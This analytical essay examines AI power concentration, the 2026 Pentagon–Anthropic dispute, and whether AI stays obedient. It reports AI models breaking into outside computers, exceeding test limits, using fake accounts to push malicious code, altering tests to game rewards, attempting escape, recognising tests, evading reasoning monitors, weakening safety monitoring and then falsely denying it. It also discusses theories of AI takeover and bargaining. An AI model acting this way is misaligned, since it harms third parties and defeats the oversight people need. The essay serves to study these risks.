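These histories also suggest that rulers are in most danger while they are replacing the old force. Turanshah, Osman and Selim all threatened soldiers who were still strong enough to stop them. Human officers might likewise act against a president who was building an AI army to replace them. But they would have to recognise the threat, and a president racing against China could present every new drone as a defence against it. Many officers would probably agree and help to deploy the drones.

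The Janissaries served the Ottoman sultans for more than two centuries before they killed one, and the dynasty outlived them by almost a hundred years. A ruler might therefore reasonably accept some danger from an AI army in exchange for safety from everybody else. The danger would be harder to accept if the ruler wanted the regime to last forever, since even a small yearly chance of losing control adds up. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of keeping control for a century is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

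### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government does not own the country's best AI, and in 2026 it fought with Anthropic over who could decide how the military used Claude, the company's AI. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws had not anticipated.

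On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and stop defence contractors from working with it. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

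Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label. The government could end the relationship, but not immediately. The Pentagon required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

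Anthropic had even less control over what the military did with Claude in the meantime. Its restrictions on Claude Gov were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A company in this position can object in court if an official breaks the contract, but it may never learn of the breach.

Each side has won once in court. In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and found no real reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model. But the Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law, and in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court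 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

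The September ruling bears directly on coups. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised military work. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov once the Pentagon was running it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon's fear is a mild version of the worry about hidden loyalties, since a company that can train a model to refuse a task could also train it to do something worse.

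But an AI system that refuses some orders is also one of the safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose. In principle, a model could permit all lawful uses and still refuse to help with a coup, but it would be hard to decide what is lawful during a crisis. A president who sent drones to surround Congress would probably claim to have the authority, and a court might need days to reject that claim. A refusal by the model would mean that its designers had overruled the president, while obedience would remove the delay that human soldiers can cause by hesitating.

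Supporters of the Pentagon also have a reasonable concern. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a president. Restrictions written into law would avoid this problem, though a legislature may take years to write them.

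Neither side forced the other to give way. The Pentagon never got Anthropic's consent, and by November it said it was no longer using Claude for war. The dispute put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, and Anthropic told the courts that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business. Anthropic was still valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. The Pentagon could do without Claude because, as Hegseth told the company in February, it had many other suppliers that had not raised such concerns. Having several suppliers makes a government less dependent on any one company, so one company's refusal does little to restrain it.

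### An order in June and a request in December

The government had more success in getting companies to stop selling a product. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

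Blocking a product is easier than forcing a company to make a good one. Officials can check whether a model is still on sale by trying to buy access to it. If they ordered unwilling researchers to build a better model, they would struggle to tell whether the researchers were doing their best. The June order therefore shows that Washington can stop other people from using a company's AI, but not that it could direct the company's research.

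The government's reported attempt to influence research was only a request. The National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their code-breaking research and wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to The New York Times. In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause. Officials might not have known about the research if the companies had not told the government about the weaknesses.

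The request made sense as a defence against foreign spies. It would also have left a powerful, secret capability with a few researchers and intelligence officials, the kind of exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Congress and the courts could not easily supervise work they did not know about.

Governments and companies would both have more to fear if one company gained a decisive lead. The Pentagon could no longer replace it with another supplier, so the company could demand much more. The president would have a strong reason to take the company over while he still had more force than it did. A takeover would move power from a few executives to a few officials, who would still need the company's engineers until AI could do the engineers' work.

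## Whether the systems stay obedient, and whether a lead buys time

Whether company executives or government officials control the winning AI, their power lasts only as long as the systems do what they intend. Depending on reliably obedient AI would be like depending on one's own hands, which have no plans of their own. Losing the systems would be terrible, but having them would not threaten anyone's authority. If the systems don't reliably obey, every advantage they gain over a rival state is also an advantage over their controllers, so the systems hold the lead rather than the people in charge.

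Today's systems mostly do as people ask, and Anthropic's monitor blocks very few of its agents' actions. The best-documented failures of 2026 happened while researchers were testing how well models could hack.

### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' computers. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have.

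The earliest case, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried eight times to end the task but had no way to. It then found another organisation's machine, took it for part of the exercise and broke in. The model considered that the machine might belong to an outsider in only 1 per cent of its reasoning.

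Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four cases to lax security and two faults in the models. The models explained away evidence against what they already believed, which is called motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so the cases look more like excessive zeal than a plot. The same faults would still be dangerous in a system that commanded weapons. An air defence system might see signs that an aircraft was an airliner and dismiss them as an enemy trick.

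In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, so a mistake in the set-up cannot explain what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

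Anthropic also had trouble finding its own cases. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the January break-in, which staff discovered in August while collecting records for METR. The company then ran a simple scan of about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million it picked out, and found nothing else as serious. A future model that could hide its misconduct from a copy of itself might escape such a search.

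### How training can teach disobedience

Some disobedience has causes that engineers can find and fix. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model may learn to earn the reward by cheating. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might instead alter the test that checks the repair. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to review them, and found cheating, broken tasks or other errors in more than 10 per cent of them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026).

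The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tried to escape from its test environment, attack other computer systems and rewrite the rules for its own rewards. The model had not behaved this badly before the extra training, and neither had Anthropic's released models.

The experiment is encouraging because it identifies a cause of misalignment that the company can remove, but it is also worrying because a model that learned to cheat on ordinary tasks went on to attack the systems around it. Anthropic does not think cheating explains all misalignment. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a decisive lead would probably come from very rapid progress, and a developer in a hurry would find it hard to stop for a month to look for bad tasks.

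### What good behaviour in a test proves

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why. Better training may have made the models more obedient as they became more capable, or the models may have become better at recognising tests, which would make the tests less informative.

OpenAI has the same difficulty. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

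On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI released its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work but scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention problems such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report also describes more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

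Passing tests is weaker evidence of loyalty if a disloyal system could recognise them. Suppose officials see a 20 per cent chance that a new system is disloyal, and that a disloyal system would behave well in every test it recognised and misbehave in a tenth of the others. The system then passes 30 tests in a row. If a disloyal system could recognise none of the tests, the chance that this one is disloyal falls to about 1 per cent. If it could recognise half of them, the chance falls to 5 per cent. If it could recognise 95 per cent of them, the chance is still about 18 per cent, so the officials have learned almost nothing.

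It is hard to predict from these results, good or bad, how a system able to defeat a great power would behave. A disloyal model today would have reason to behave well because a rebellion would fail, and a much stronger model might not have that reason. But the models involved in the break-ins lacked their usual safeguards, and in four cases they also had false information about where they were. The results do show that the leading companies can't yet explain all of their models' misbehaviour, even when people can still stop the models.

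### Whether people can say what they want

Obedience may not be enough if people can't describe what they want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that people could choose sensibly among a superintelligence's options, since many might not fit any human concept. Nobody can give a direct example of something beyond human understanding, so he imagines humans who faithfully serve ants.

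| What the ants' instructions lead the humans to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks that ants understand | The humans build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they are helpless when the ants start dying. |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | The humans breed anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them. |
| Study freely, but act only as before | The humans identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. |
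| Give information only | The humans can warn of predators but cannot explain infection. |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | The humans lead infected ants away but may not use a fungicide. |
| Do anything except change the anthill | The humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth. |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A human council argues about it, then sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light. |

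If ants could instruct humans, strict instructions would waste most of what the humans could do, and loose ones would let the humans do things the ants would never have imagined. Conitzer finds no fully satisfactory instruction in between. A holder competing with a rival might also give up the abilities that made its lead decisive if it kept its AI within human understanding.

The argument assumes that superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants. Conitzer accepts that many researchers may have weaker systems in mind, and that people might understand much more with enough time and help. A king from the year 1300 could not have given instructions about banking software, but unlike an ant, he could have learned to. Still, Conitzer doubts that people could come to understand everything important, and sees a hint of this limit in quantum physics, which people still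 lack a good intuitive grasp of after a century.

Even so, some aims are easy to specify. "Stop every missile before it reaches our cities" is clear enough for a president to tell whether the system succeeded. "Keep our country free and prosperous for a million years" is much harder, because the system would have to decide what freedom means in conditions that nobody has imagined. Conitzer's problem is therefore a bigger obstacle to using a lead well, or making it permanent, than to winning a war with it.

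### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

If the systems do have aims of their own, they may seek power, but their controllers would not automatically lose theirs. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power to do things from power over people. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so able to do more, and her patients can also do more because they are healthy. But if one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other person loses power.

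Bales describes three ways people could lose power to AI. In domination, AI wrongly controls what people do. In incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives, perhaps because AI has taken the land and energy they need. In disenfranchisement, people no longer influence the direction of civilisation. A president could therefore be disenfranchised while living in comfort and taking orders from nobody, if AI systems decided everything that mattered beyond his country's borders.

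How much people lose depends heavily on the systems' goals. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs few resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more. That system might take resources people need and treat even minor human interference as a threat.

Bales also argues that AI would have most reason to control people while its abilities were in a middle range, because a weaker system could not control them and a much stronger one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. He calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. An AI above it might not give people orders but could still take their land or energy. He concludes that the argument that AI would radically disempower people is fairly strong if AI becomes vastly more capable than they are and has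 unlimited ambitions, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

### Whether misaligned systems would bargain

Force uses up resources, and states can often get what they want with fewer by trading. Bales suggests that AI might do the same. If a system attacked, people would try to shut it down, with help from whatever AI they still controlled. They could also threaten to retaliate. If their weapons could survive an attack and do enough damage, a selfish system might leave them most of Earth and take the rest of the galaxy.

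How good a deal people could get depends on how likely the system is to win. Suppose a system wants as many resources as possible and has a 30 per cent chance of seizing everything, but would otherwise get nothing. It should accept any secure offer above 30 per cent. If its chance is 99 per cent, people could keep only 1 per cent. People could keep more if fighting would destroy some of the resources. If a war would destroy a fifth of them, even a system with a 99 per cent chance of winning could expect only about 79 per cent (0.99 × 0.8), so people could keep about a fifth.

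A decisive lead could weaken its holder's position in these negotiations. In a world with several strong AI systems, people could ally with some against others. A holder that had disabled its rivals' AI would have no other AI to ally with against its own systems. Bales takes a small reason to think otherwise from research on trade and war between states. Trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but having many other trading partners can make it more likely, because each country then loses less by fighting one of them. A lone AI could trade only with people, so it might value peace with them more, though only while it needed something from them.

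The researcher Katja Grace has argued that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that the two cannot talk, even though ants could do useful work in spaces too small for people. AI and people can already talk, but trade also requires each side to believe the other's promises. A government that can retrain or delete a system at any time will find it hard to reassure that system, and a system that expects to be much stronger next year cannot easily promise to keep this year's agreement.

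Even a successful bargain might leave people without control. Farmers could destroy their honeybees, but they protect them because the bees pollinate crops. A government in the bees' position would not be in charge, though it would be fairly safe while it remained useful.

### What Anthropic's six-week delay bought

Aschenbrenner's answer to such worries was that a leader could use part of its lead to make AI safe. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had done something like this by delaying its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading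 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its researcher Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the effect is small because research continues during the delay. Engineers can keep improving their methods and existing models, then apply what they learn when pretraining begins.

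If the estimate is right, the delay gained little time, and for the same reason it probably reduced Anthropic's research lead only slightly. Because nobody can steal a model before it is built, the delay may still improve security.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median delays for the first two milestones and, for superintelligence, estimates from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

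| Wait before each new model can speed up research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These waits have a larger effect than the delay to pretraining because they slow the loop in which AI improves AI. But researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait for every model gains only about four months.

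### How long a lead would have to be

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because he doubts researchers are close to knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Kokotajlo and five colleagues want the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 under a verified agreement, according to Axios' *First look*.

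The American lead is much shorter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at about seven months on average, and perhaps two more if unreleased models count. Even if the United States used all of that time, it would have less than Amodei's lower figure.

But Chinese companies learn from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them too. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies close half of that gap by training on American models' answers. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. Limits on American companies' chips would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

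If China progressed at half its present speed without new American models to copy, a complete American halt could last 14 months before China caught up from seven months behind. That would cover the lower end of Amodei's estimate but fall far short of Lifland's. There may also be less time than either figure assumes. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

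### Whether a leader would spend it

Companies have sometimes given up part of a lead. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes this remark but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining would have begun without a delay or when it does begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its stock market prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that some delay took place. Anthropic's new products still came out during the autumn.

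Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors like caution, but it suggests they did not expect the delay to do much damage. A year-long pause might get a very different response.

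The pressure not to stop is strong. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In a letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A holder with a decisive lead would face less of this pressure, but only if it knew how far ahead it was. Even then, it might prefer to use its lead against rivals before they could catch up.

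Getting ahead can also use up the time that a lead is supposed to provide. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to superintelligence makes others race too. If a company reaches a dangerous capability six months earlier by racing and then waits six months, it resumes work when it would have reached that capability anyway. Its researchers may have learned more from studying the dangerous model than they would have from weaker ones. But any rivals that sped up to keep pace would also be closer to building such a model, and they might not wait.
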